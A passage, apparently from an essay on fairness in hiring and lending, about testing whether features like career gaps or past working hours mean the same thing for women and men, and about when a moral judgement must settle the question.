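The last result could occur if most of the women had left work to care for children and most of the men had lost their jobs for poor performance. The same number of years would then measure different things for women and men. The test would solve the problem without a separate rule for each gender.

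The hospital would need about 175 people with gaps and 175 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 standard deviations. It would need about 1,400 people in total to detect a difference of the same size between men's and women's losses, so hospitals would probably have to pool their results. A lender has a harder task, because it sees repayment only from people it approves. It could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject because of the disputed feature, and compare their repayments with those of other borrowers.

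Before counting past working hours towards similarity, the hospital should ask whether the job requires one person to work 40 hours, or whether two people could share the shifts at a reasonable cost. If they could, the requirement comes from how the hospital organises the work, and past hours are a weak reason to treat Maria differently.

Some disputes would remain even if everybody accepted the test results. Suppose a two-year career gap makes engineers of either gender slightly worse at their jobs for six months, and women take most of the gaps because they do most of the childcare. The hospital could count the gap because it affects the work, or disregard it because women shouldn't bear the whole burden of raising children. As Fleisher argues, this choice requires a moral judgement that similarity can't supply. A legislature, court or regulator could make the choice for all employers,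 so a hospital that disregarded gaps wouldn't be at a disadvantage to its competitors.
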